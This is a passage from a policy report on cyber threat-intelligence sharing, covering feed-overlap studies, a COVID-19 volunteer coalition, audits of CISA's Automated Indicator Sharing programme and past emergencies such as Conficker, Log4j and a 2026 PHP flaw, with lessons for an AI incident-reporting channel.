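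Expensive data has similar gaps. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) analysed 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from two leading vendors, dating from 2013 to 2018. One of the researchers was an intern at a company that subscribed to both vendors, whose kind of service costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors said they tracked, an average of only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators, depending on the type, appeared in both feeds. There were only 44 of these, and they typically reached the second feed more than a month after the first.

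This overlap is worrying because it suggests that each vendor finds only a small share of the indicators attackers use. As a rough calculation, if each vendor found the same number of indicators, picked at random from all that existed, then 4% of the combined list would appear in both feeds if each had found about 8% of the total, and 2.5% would if each had found about 5%. Real vendors don't search at random, so each may cover more than this if they watch different regions or industries, or less if they both notice the same conspicuous attacks.

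Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, examined whether shared records contain what a defender needs. They collected about 6 million records from public sources in STIX, a standard format with fields for attackers, methods and defences as well as indicators. Contributors seldom supplied this useful context, and more than 90% of the records were malware signatures or web addresses. About 72% of the web addresses appeared by the day VirusTotal had them, but malware signatures were much slower to appear. About 19% of the records on attackers contained incorrect information, and only 0.09% of the indicator records included a rule for detecting the attack.

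### A volunteer group with 4,000 members

In March 2020 a security specialist at Sophos founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, in which volunteers pooled information on criminals exploiting the pandemic. Anyone could join, and the coalition published a free list of malicious domains. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined openly as researchers and tracked the list from the end of March to the start of July.

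More than 4,000 people signed up for the coalition within three months, but only 47 contributed indicators through its main submission system, and ten of those made 90% of the contributions. Activity peaked about a week and a half after the coalition began. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that growth may have discouraged sharing, because contributors could not know who among thousands of strangers would see their information or profit from it. Recipients often had to guess how a contributor had found an indicator.

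Most submissions never reached the published list, and only about 5% of the domains that members submitted through the main system did. The coalition first had volunteers check submissions by hand, then switched to VirusTotal as the number grew. It automatically accepted a domain if at least ten scanners had flagged it and dropped it if fewer than four had. Companies supplied most of the list, and the coalition lowered the threshold for some companies it trusted.

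The rule kept false alarms down but defeated much of the coalition's purpose, because the coalition had set out to find new threats that existing defences missed, and the rule required those defences to recognise them. No more than 27 scanners agreed on any domain, and only 23 detected more than 5% of the list, so a domain with ten detections was already well known. Only 2.6% of the 46,832 domains contained a word related to COVID-19, slightly fewer than contained "whatsapp".

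The list still had some value. A browser warning service or the companies that manage domain names had already acted against 58.4% of its domains before the coalition listed them. That figure was only 25.1% for domains related to COVID-19, the coalition's original subject, so the list added more there. Quad9, a service that blocks malicious domains for its users, had been blocking as few as 30% of the listed domains. After it adopted the list in May 2020, it blocked almost all of them.

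Sophos' *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) also reflects on how much it would have helped to have the community, the technical systems and the links with companies such as Quad9 in place when the crisis began. The coalition had to build all of these while its volunteers' enthusiasm was already fading. By June, when it introduced a tool that let ordinary members vet submissions, few were active enough to use it.

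### Why people value groups whose data is thin

This is partly because users want something other than complete data. For the 2020 study, Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan, all from organisations that bought threat intelligence. All 14 valued context, or information that helped them understand and explain an event. Only half mentioned timeliness, and three mentioned price. They cared a lot about saving their analysts' time, so they preferred a short list with few false alarms, even though such a list probably misses more attacks.

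They also valued being able to ask questions, which a count of overlapping indicators would not measure. Eight described sending queries to a vendor's analysts, usually with an allowance of around ten a year. The head of one security team judged a provider partly by whether it could explain where its information came from.

*The Evolution of Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)* (Brown and Lee, 2019), a survey report for the training organisation SANS, found that sharing groups offered points of contact and advice on good practice as well as data. Bouwman and colleagues likewise concluded that an important part of the COVID-19 coalition's value may have been the network of peers it assembled at short notice. This remains a guess, because they did not analyse members' conversations, for reasons of confidentiality. Pulsedive's *Sharing, Compared Part 1* (2024) reports that emotional support was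 critical for a subset of respondents, which makes sense because people who deal with intrusions can discuss them with few outsiders.

A less flattering explanation is that users can't tell how good the data is. Nobody has a complete list of attacks to check a feed against, and most of the 14 interviewees relied on informal judgement. One bank asked four vendors about an attacker its own team had observed. One vendor knew nothing and another was wrong, so after a few more tests the bank chose the two that had been right. Buyers who never run such a test may be paying for a vendor's reputation.

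The surveys and the measurements also covered different kinds of sharing. The measured data came mostly from public or commercial feeds, or from an open group, whereas Swiss members talked in private about incidents that never entered a feed. Those conversations may well have been timelier and more detailed. The manager of a threat intelligence team at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that the company's network of peers in its sector quite often had information before its paid providers did. But no study has measured what members of a closed group tell one another and whether it prevents attacks. Nor has any study randomly assigned firms to a channel, so if members suffered fewer breaches, the reason could be that better-run firms are more likely to join.

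### What applies to AI developers

The findings on effort and reciprocity matter more for an AI channel than those on overlap and delay, because the channel would carry a few long reports rather than streams of indicators. Greater effort was associated with less sharing even in a network where members could respond with a short comment. For an AI incident report, engineers would have to reconstruct events and lawyers would have to approve the wording, which is another reason to ask only for a brief notice at first. An agency that receives only a few reports can also answer each one properly, unlike a service that handles millions of indicators.

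The Swiss result may apply less to the decision to report at all. Members of MELANI-net decided for themselves what to share, whereas executives and lawyers would probably decide whether an AI developer reports a stolen model. Personal trust might then mainly affect what happens after a report, such as how frankly the developer's engineers answer an agency's questions.

A government could easily repeat the coalition's mistake with VirusTotal by requiring a second source before it warns other developers about a report. Wanting confirmation is reasonable, but when a company discovers a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model, there may be no second source, so this rule would filter out the newest and most useful reports. It would be better for government specialists to question the developer and, where possible, test the model themselves.

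Infrequent reports can attract more attention. An analyst at a bank told Bouwman and colleagues that his team tended to ignore constant emails from a trusted group but was likely to look into messages from another source that wrote twice a year. A rare report from a frontier developer should get similar attention if the recipients know the sender and understand the subject. But people who exchange only a few reports a year have little chance to get to know each other. Swiss members could meet whenever a threat interested them, but contacts in an AI channel would probably need regular meetings or drills to build the same familiarity before an emergency.

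## Government audits of US threat-sharing programmes

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law) required the US government to set up a system for exchanging threat information with companies. It also required inspectors general, the independent auditors inside federal departments, to report to Congress every two years on how agencies were sharing information. As a result, more is publicly known about CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service (AIS) than about most private feeds or closed groups. AIS membership grew for four years and then fell by about two-thirds, and the volume of data came to depend on one federal agency and later on one private company.

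### How AIS works

The agreement an organisation signs to join AIS determines what it receives, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Federal agencies sign the Multilateral Information-Sharing Agreement and get the federal collection. Companies, state governments, ISACs and foreign partners sign the AIS Terms of Use and get the public collection, which is open to every participant. Organisations outside the federal government can also sign a Cyber Information-Sharing and Collaboration Agreement to get a restricted collection.

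Members can then voluntarily submit threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking a malicious address, in the STIX format. Software checks each submission and passes any possible personal information to an analyst, who deletes personal details not directly related to the threat. CISA also removes the contributor's name, and it needs a non-federal contributor's consent before identifying it to other agencies. For example, if a bank submits the address of a fake login page and the name of an employee who fell for it, the other participants should receive the address but not the name of the employee or the bank.

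CISA adds indicators to AIS from commercial data, its own alerts and classified sources, after analysts have removed any classified details. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) explains that the background to an indicator from a classified source may stay classified, so a recipient can get an address without the reason for suspecting it. Since an upgrade in March 2022, CISA can also attach a score showing whether it could corroborate an item, which members can use to filter what they receive. AIS then sends the data from machine to machine in real time. CISA's count of participants excludes organisations that receive the data indirectly, through an ISAC or a commercial security product.

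### Many members, few contributors

The table shows CISA's figures as the inspector general published them in 2025. The last column includes defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Non-federal participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
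| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

Very few members contributed to AIS, even as it grew. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018. Of the 17 participants the auditors asked about quality, 11 said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do, while five found the service effective or helpful. CISA had no staff working only on AIS in those years. The programme manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018, although membership grew by a third that year.

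By 2020 CISA was reporting 304 participants and 12 million indicators, more than two and a half times the 2019 indicator count. The DHS Office of Inspector General could not confirm the 12 million figure. In 2018 CISA had shut down the dashboard that produced such counts because it was short of staff, so it had to ask contractors to query the system. It also gave the auditors two diagrams of its archive that showed the data going to different places. When the auditors recommended a formal process for verifying the count, CISA replied that it had introduced the corroboration score, which is unrelated to counting indicators.

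Complaints about quality also continued. Most of the eight participants that gave feedback for the 2022 audit said the indicators lacked context, and some recipients had received alerts about addresses that turned out to be legitimate. Li and colleagues had found the same fault in 21 of the 47 feeds they measured. CISA responded by improving its list of addresses that AIS should never flag, but it had lost two contractors who supported the service when their funding ran out in August 2021.

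The number of AIS participants halved in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by less than a fifth. In 2022 there were only 15 fewer participants, but indicators fell by 92%. A federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million indicators had stopped, and the federal collection shrank by 99%. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, an account of the inspector general's 2024 audit. The audit did not name the agency, and CISA did not answer The Record's questions about why the agency had left.

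The 2024 audit also criticised CISA for having no strategy for recruiting contributors and for pausing its outreach in May 2022. The auditors tried to interview CISA's senior leaders but never found out the reason for the pause. One major organisation learned about AIS only through its own research. The pause cannot explain most of the lost membership, because the largest drop came in 2021. Some of the agencies and companies no longer counted as members may have switched to receiving the data through an intermediary.

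Volume recovered in 2024 because one private cybersecurity platform joined in March and began passing on indicators from its own customers. It added more than 4 million indicators to each of the two main collections, or 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. CISA probably counted the same indicators twice, because its total is the sum of the three collections and the DHS Office of Inspector General had noted in 2020 that the federal one included what CISA shared with private organisations. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million, compared with 1.1 million in 2023.

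The restricted collection held 6,151 items in 2024, less than half as many as in 2023. The audits include no finding on whether these items were more useful than the millions in the other collections.

CISA officials told the auditors for the 2025 report that AIS costs an average of $1 million a month to run. If the cost was the same in 2023 and 2024, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 to just over $1 when the platform joined, an apparent tenfold gain in efficiency. At that rate, AIS also costs more than $110,000 a year for each direct participant. For 2021 and 2022, CISA could give only its total spending on information sharing, $31 million and $35 million, because it had not kept separate accounts for AIS.

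### What the audits can show

These audits are good evidence of who used AIS, whether CISA followed the law, and what reasons officials gave for the problems, but much weaker evidence of whether the service helped anyone. For the 2025 report, the DHS Office of Inspector General asked 135 participants for feedback, and only 10, all private organisations, gave any. They said AIS was useful and effective, but participants who had stopped paying attention to it would have had little reason to reply. The auditors also judged whether CISA shared information promptly and adequately by looking at 17 items from each year, out of more than 11 million.

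The 2020, 2022 and 2025 audits do not estimate how many attacks AIS prevented. Such an estimate would be hard to make because an auditor would need to know which recipients had blocked a listed address before an attacker used it against them, and whether some other source would have warned them anyway. CISA does not seem to have collected this information.

Figures from other departments, published in the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), suggest that much of the new volume went unused. The report combines the work of seven inspectors general. The AIS total rose almost tenfold from 2023 to 2024, but the number of items the Justice Department received through AIS fell by a third, from 184,310 to 123,172. The Energy Department's number rose by about half, to 274,972. The Commerce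 Department didn't keep count. Senior prosecutors could not recall using any information shared under the law as evidence in a case, although the law's main purpose was to stop attacks.

After the 2024 audit, CISA planned to evaluate whether AIS was worth keeping and expected to finish by July 2025. In September 2025, when the 2015 sharing law was about to expire, it had no approved plan for the service. It promised to finish evaluating the costs and benefits by the end of June 2026.

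### Why other auditors were more favourable

The joint report, published in December 2025, reached very different conclusions from the DHS audits. The inspectors found that sharing had improved over the previous two years and was generally timely and adequate, and they made no recommendations. This is partly because the law required them to assess whether agencies had sufficient procedures, classified information properly and protected personal data, all of which an agency can do while sharing little that anyone uses.

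The definitions were also generous. The inspectors counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or as quickly as operationally possible, so a warning could qualify and still arrive too late to help. The body of the joint report includes complaints from several agencies. The Treasury Department's security center said that information from CISA arrived several weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Defense Intelligence Agency could not act on one report from another agency in May 2023 because it was inaccurate. Commerce said that many AIS indicators came without enough information to tell whether they were still relevant, and the Energy Department said that the number of indicators was wearing out its industry partners.

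The choice of years also made the results look better, because participation and volume were both close to their lowest in 2023 and almost any change by 2024 would have looked like progress. The inspectors reported the increase from 1.1 million to 10.3 million indicators without mentioning that one company accounted for most of it.

In March 2026 the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) also called the department's sharing adequate. It was more thorough than the DHS audits in one respect. The security center had sent only four early warnings in two years, and the office that works with banks had sent 118 notices, so the auditors could read all of them. But they mainly judged what Treasury sent and treated its difficulties in receiving information as a side issue. Management replied that these difficulties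 had done no harm.

Treasury's security center had declined to use AIS. It said the service sent too many indicators that the center could not act on and that the 2022 upgrade had not fixed this, so it got CISA's indicators through a commercial aggregator instead. It also complained that partners passed on other people's reports without checking them, and that some of these turned out not to be threats. A department can therefore pass its audit without using the government's main sharing service, which suggests that the audit's standard depends little on whether AIS is useful.

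Treasury's experience with banks is more encouraging. In earlier years, its financial-sector office reported that companies were reluctant to share sensitive information because they feared it would be misused. In 2023 and 2024 the office reported no such reluctance, which the auditors connect with a memorandum among financial regulators on how to treat non-public information. This is the office's account, and the auditors did not survey the banks, but the change is some evidence that clear handling rules can make companies more willing to share.

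The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Cybersecurity* (2025), a two-page summary published that July, concluded that the 2015 sharing law had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. GAO was comparing this with the period before the law, when companies had no readily available way to send the government threat information. By that standard, AIS is an improvement even with 105 members. The summary relied on GAO's earlier work and on inspectors' reports published up to 2023, so it did not cover the further fall in membership in 2023 or the dependence on one company in 2024.

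In 2023, GAO found that all seven agencies had written the policies the law required. CISA had also made agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies so that agencies with technical difficulties could get AIS data more easily. But GAO also listed long-standing barriers to sharing, and according to a legal commentary on JD Supra, its findings confirmed that some key agencies still had more work to do. GAO and the DHS inspector general disagree less than their headlines suggest, because GAO credited the law with creating policies and tools, while the DHS auditors examined how well one of those tools was working.

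### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

An AI incident channel would probably resemble CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative more than its Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme, because both involve people who plan and respond together. Auditors have published much less about the collaborative than about AIS. In early 2024, several unnamed participants complained to Politico that the collaborative was badly managed, slow to act on tips and short of technical experts.

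In June 2024, *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform*, a report by the outside advisers on the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, proposed that the collaborative concentrate on operations, clarify who could be a member and build a "smart rolodex" of its partners, according to MeriTalk's summary. The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria* presented the proposals as a response to members' complaints. It is a little surprising that the partnership still needed a good directory after about three years, since it exists largely so that partners know whom to contact.

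CISA (2024) replied that it was moving its membership records to a new system, which would let staff see a member's dealings with other parts of the agency. It also said it would use a series of exercises to review how well its arrangements for convening and coordinating members worked. Exercises would not show whether the collaborative had limited the damage from real attacks, and neither the anonymous complaints nor the advisers' proposals measured that.

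### Cuts since 2025

*CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) reported that CISA had lost roughly 1,000 employees, nearly a third of its workforce, by June 2025. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported that the acting director planned to hire about 300 people, but the administration's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions and cutting over $700 million. The agency has had no confirmed director since the end of the Biden administration, and its first acting director of 2026 lost the post in February. The employees who left included David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that notified organisations about ransomware.

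Industry leaders and state and local officials told one senator that CISA had become less responsive and that staff turnover had disrupted its services. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Nobody has published response times from before and after the cuts, and the complaints became public through a letter from Democratic members of Congress who opposed the cuts. In August 2026 these lawmakers asked GAO to investigate, and GAO was still deciding whether to do so. The AIS figures can't show whether the cuts made services worse, because they end in 2024 and most AIS members had left by then.

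The cuts also affected organisations that worked with CISA. In March 2025 DHS dissolved the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had allowed companies and officials to discuss threats together without holding public meetings. The DHS Office of Inspector General had reported in 2022 that a working group under this council helped CISA talk with companies and state governments about sharing. At the end of September 2025 CISA stopped funding the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. The ISAC began charging membership fees, so local governments that had used it for free had to pay or leave. People could still call contacts they already had, but both decisions made it harder to make new ones, and the effect may take years to show.

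CISA now says it wants to rebuild these relationships. In October 2026, it promised deeper partnerships in a new strategy (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). The strategy sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing the agency's capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In a November memo, the acting chief told senior leaders to consider a set of priorities, including partnerships, in every decision (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). It is too early to tell whether these steps have brought companies back.

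### Lessons for a channel with few members

AIS could in principle have reduced its dependence on one contributor by recruiting more. An AI channel mostly can't do this because there are so few frontier developers, but it can prepare for a member's departure. The federal agency that stopped contributing to AIS objected to moving data between two systems, and a second way of delivering the data might have solved that problem. Members of an AI channel could agree on a fallback in advance, such as handing over files in person, so that a member that objects to one system can still contribute.

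A departure would also be harder to notice than in AIS, where the loss of 9 million indicators showed up in the annual figures. A developer that normally sends three reports a year could stop, and for many months this would look like a quiet period. One remedy is to have each developer confirm every month or quarter that it has nothing to report. A false confirmation would be a deliberate lie by a named person, which is riskier than saying nothing.

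The number of reports would be an even worse measure of success for AI than it was for AIS. It rises when developers have more incidents, when they split one incident into several reports, and when they send trivial reports to look cooperative. Better measures would be how long a developer waited for an answer from someone who understood the report, whether the government warned anyone as a result, and what the recipients then did. With so few reports, auditors could read every one, as Treasury's did. They should also ask recipients for feedback soon after each warning, since few AIS participants answered when the auditors asked.

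An incident channel depends on its staff. A developer that reports a stolen model and hears nothing for a week has less reason to report the next incident, and complaints about the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative suggest that this can happen even in a partnership built for close cooperation. Having someone spend only a fifth of their time on the channel, as CISA did with Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2018, would be a poor start. The government needs at least two people who know each developer's staff and can understand its reports, so that the relationship survives when one leaves.

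## Case reports from CERTs and past cyber emergencies

Auditors could count what passed through AIS because the sharing was automated. In an emergency, people share much of the important information by phone, email or private chat, and most of the record comes from reports that responders write afterwards. Four famous emergencies between 1988 and 2026 suggest that people who already know each other can reach the right engineers quickly. Those relationships help much less with getting millions of users to install a fix or keeping a secret among a hundred companies.

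### How a CERT handles a report

A CERT's work on a software flaw begins with intake, when a researcher sends a report to a published address and someone acknowledges it. In triage, the team decides whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and who has to fix it. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that the security team for PHP, the programming language behind most websites, does not give a verdict until a member has read the report and tried to reproduce the problem. Checking reports this way takes a lot of time now that AI helps people find flaws. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 flaws and also handled over 100 reports that described no real flaw, repeated an earlier report or described a problem nobody could reproduce.

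The team and the software's makers then work under an embargo, an agreement to keep the details private until a fix is ready. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) calls this practice, coordinated disclosure, the most important principle, because publishing the details gives them to every attacker. An embargo needs a time limit, or a slow vendor could leave users exposed indefinitely. The CERT at Carnegie Mellon normally publishes the details 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not there is a fix.

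In a coordinated release, everyone publishes at an agreed time. The PHP Foundation's guide tells maintainers to release the fixed version before the advisory, so that users who read about the flaw can already protect themselves. Organisations that repackage the software need the fix in advance, and each one is another possible source of a leak.

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, whose current version has five labels.

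| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | People in the organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels depend on good faith and work only if everyone who passes on the information also passes on the label. A developer might mark an account of a dangerous capability red and a warning based on it amber, so that other companies could act on the warning without seeing the account.

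### The Morris worm and the first CERT

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that spread to several thousand computers, usually estimated at about a tenth of the internet. Nobody had the job of coordinating a response. But the internet was still small, and many of the people who ran its computers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere knew one another. They took the program apart together, and within about 12 hours the Berkeley group had worked out how to slow it.

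Responders to the Morris worm struggled mainly because they communicated over the network it was clogging. A friend of Robert Morris, the worm's author, sent an anonymous warning the night the worm spread, with advice on stopping it, but the warning reached few people in time because the computers that should have relayed it were overloaded or disconnected. Administrators who unplugged their machines to protect them also cut themselves off from the fixes.

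Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, who worked on the response at MIT, wrote in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) that the informal network of friends had worked well, but that an administrator with no friend at another university did not know whom to call there at three in the morning. Someone who did get a call could not easily check that the caller was really from MIT or that the proposed fix was safe.

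Within weeks of the 1988 worm, Carnegie Mellon opened a CERT with a phone number that someone would answer at any hour, so administrators without connections knew whom to call. It is less clear how much faster a CERT would have ended the 1988 emergency, since volunteers had largely contained the worm within a few days.

### Conficker

Conficker was a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in late 2008 and infected millions of them. The infected computers checked for instructions at internet domains on a list that changed every day. If defenders registered or blocked those domains first, the worm's author would be unable to send instructions.

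In early 2009 an informal group formed to do this. According to Route Fifty (2011), it had more than 30 members, including technology companies, domain registrars, universities, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Some of the researchers had already worked together against other networks of hijacked computers. The group also needed the registries that run internet domains to cooperate, and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, could put it in touch with them. This became urgent when a new version of the worm began using domains under more than 100 national and other suffixes, and the group had only weeks to contact registries that most members had never dealt with.

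ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* lists trust as a critical element of the partnership and says communication channels were essential to the response. The channels carried lists of domains to block, which the registries could act on without deciding who was behind the worm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* quotes the later lessons-learned report, which found that nearly everyone interviewed considered the blocking a success. But the working group failed to clean the infected computers. Blocking the domains took the cooperation of a few hundred people at most, while cleaning the computers would have required action from millions of owners, few of whom had any connection with the group.

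Members mostly criticized the government's role. One interviewee described it as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", according to Route Fifty's *Is government the odd man out in cyber defense?* (2011). This is hard to reconcile with a membership list that included two federal agencies, unless their staff mostly listened. Some interviewees wanted the government to communicate and collaborate more, while others thought companies could manage the response better without it. These complaints suggest that an agency can belong to a group for months without anyone agreeing on its job. They are weaker evidence that a government has nothing to contribute.

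Conficker is also the best evidence that a channel can be set up after an emergency begins. The Conficker Working Group had no charter or staff when the worm appeared, yet it achieved its main technical aim. But its members could draw on existing friendships, and the worm spread over months, while a developer whose model weights are being copied may have only hours.

### Log4j

Log4j is a free component that logs what a program does, and developers had built it into millions of systems. On 24 November 2021, an Alibaba security engineer privately reported a serious flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. The engineer easily found the right people to tell, but the flaw became public on 9 December, before most users could install a fix.

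CISA had launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative only four months before the Log4j emergency. It used the collaborative to coordinate with large technology companies and published a shared list of affected products, which probably spared many organisations from having to ask every supplier separately. Even after a CISA warning, an organisation such as a hospital still had to find out which of its machines contained Log4j. The organisations that responded best already knew where they used it and had the staff to act, but few could do this at the necessary speed, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure*. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

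The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and executives, in February 2022, and the board's first case was the flaw in Log4j. The board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but it may have missed some because it could not compel anyone to give evidence and many victims had no duty to report an attack.

The board also asked China's government when it had learned of the flaw. CBS News reported its answer that Alibaba told the industry ministry on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache and several days after the news was public. China then penalised the company for the delay. A Chinese rule that took effect in September 2021 requires makers of network products to report flaws to the ministry within two days. The board worried that the rule could give the Chinese government time to exploit flaws before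 anyone had fixed them. Any government that asks for early notice raises a similar worry, even if it intends to use the reports only for defence.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. A developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking other software, and the team made decisions by consensus. Nobody could demonstrate an attack, and work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls this delay a structural failure and says the team is changing its process so that a majority can decide.

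On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was running an AI-assisted audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Calif knew to contact Volker Dusch, whom the PHP Foundation had engaged to work on AI and security, and emailed him to ask for an urgent meeting (Barnes 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). The fix changed 390 files and came out 71 days after the first report.

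The PHP team used this time to prepare the people who would have to distribute the fix. It worked with Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributors, since most users get PHP from them, and with companies such as Cloudflare that could block attacks on websites whose owners had not yet updated. The team had no direct contacts at the large cloud hosts, so OpenAI and the security company Wiz approached them on its behalf. These introductions are probably the clearest example in the four cases of how existing relationships can help, although a list of phone numbers compiled years earlier could have filled the same gap.

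By the end, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, which the team had planned to lift on Thursday 22 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that it broke on the Tuesday in several places at once. Someone posted about the flaws on the forum Hacker News, the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that they were real, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the forum user later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo. If so, someone had passed on the information without saying it was under embargo.

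The PHP team moved the release forward a day, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday. At 07:41 that morning Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software, published its own fixed copies. Anyone could study the fix to work out the flaw while most users were still waiting for a fixed version. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that other vendors had confirmed attacks, that the group's guidelines allowed early release in that case, and that he told the group immediately. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replies that the vendors had seen only failed attempts and that Chainguard did not consult the PHP team.

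Barnes sides with the foundation, arguing that attackers are always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. He seems right. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, but the PHP team had found no working attack when it released the fix. Lorenc has a stronger argument, though. On 16 October a researcher told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP, and the company found the flaw that night by giving a frontier AI model a basic prompt. If a hint is now enough to rediscover a flaw, an embargo protects users for less time than it used to, and sharing the secret with a large group is riskier. The members could have avoided much of the dispute by agreeing beforehand what evidence would end the embargo and who would decide.

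Bad advice also spread after the leak. Daubois found that the public had the severity about right, but the most widely repeated temporary fix addressed only the other, less prominent flaw. None of the articles he read mentioned the measure the official advisory put first. A team that expects a leak can write a short public notice in advance, with instructions that are safe to publish before the fix is out.

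The NSA (2026) and CISA published warnings on the day of the release, and organisations took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) describes operators spending that day working out whether they ran PHP, much as they had with Log4j. On 27 October, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported what appeared to be the first successful attack, on a decoy server. A day later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and a network linked to the US government.

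Even so, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. The preparation may have prevented mass attacks, or they may have been less likely than people feared, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which. The defenders lost about a day to the leak. They had already lost far more time to the security team's indecision, and researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a fix, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

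### What famous cases leave out

People wrote about these four emergencies because they were alarming. Hardly anyone outside the PHP project will study how its team coordinated the disclosure of the 15 flaws it had published in the months before. If routine embargoes usually hold, the famous cases exaggerate how often embargoes fail. They could also make relationships look more valuable than they are, because responders remember the calls that worked and may never learn about calls nobody thought to make.

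Participants wrote or informed much of the record. A core member of the Conficker group wrote ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), and the PHP Foundation's account of October 2026 appeared on the day of the release, with an appeal for funding. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011) is somewhat more independent because a contractor wrote it, but the Department of Homeland Security funded the work and the contractor relied on interviews with members of the group. The report still includes harsh remarks about the government.

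The Cyber Safety Review Board consulted about 80 organisations and individuals on Log4j, according to ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j*, so it did not depend on one group's memory. But it was only partly independent, because its chair was a senior official at Homeland Security, the department that contains CISA, and its deputy chair was a Google executive. The board's leaders also evaluated their own work, calling the Log4j review "a successful proof of concept" in *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023). The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so the United States had lost this reviewer before the PHP emergency.

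Successes without a standing channel are especially easy to miss. If an engineer phones a friend at another company and the two fix a problem that afternoon, neither has much reason to write a report. Conficker is a rare exception, and the group that fought it became famous partly because the worm did. A fairer test would take a random sample of incidents from several CERTs' files, including routine ones, and compare how long it took to reach the right person when the parties had and had not dealt with each other before. CERTs have the records to do this, although they would need the reporters' consent.

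### Where a CERT should sit

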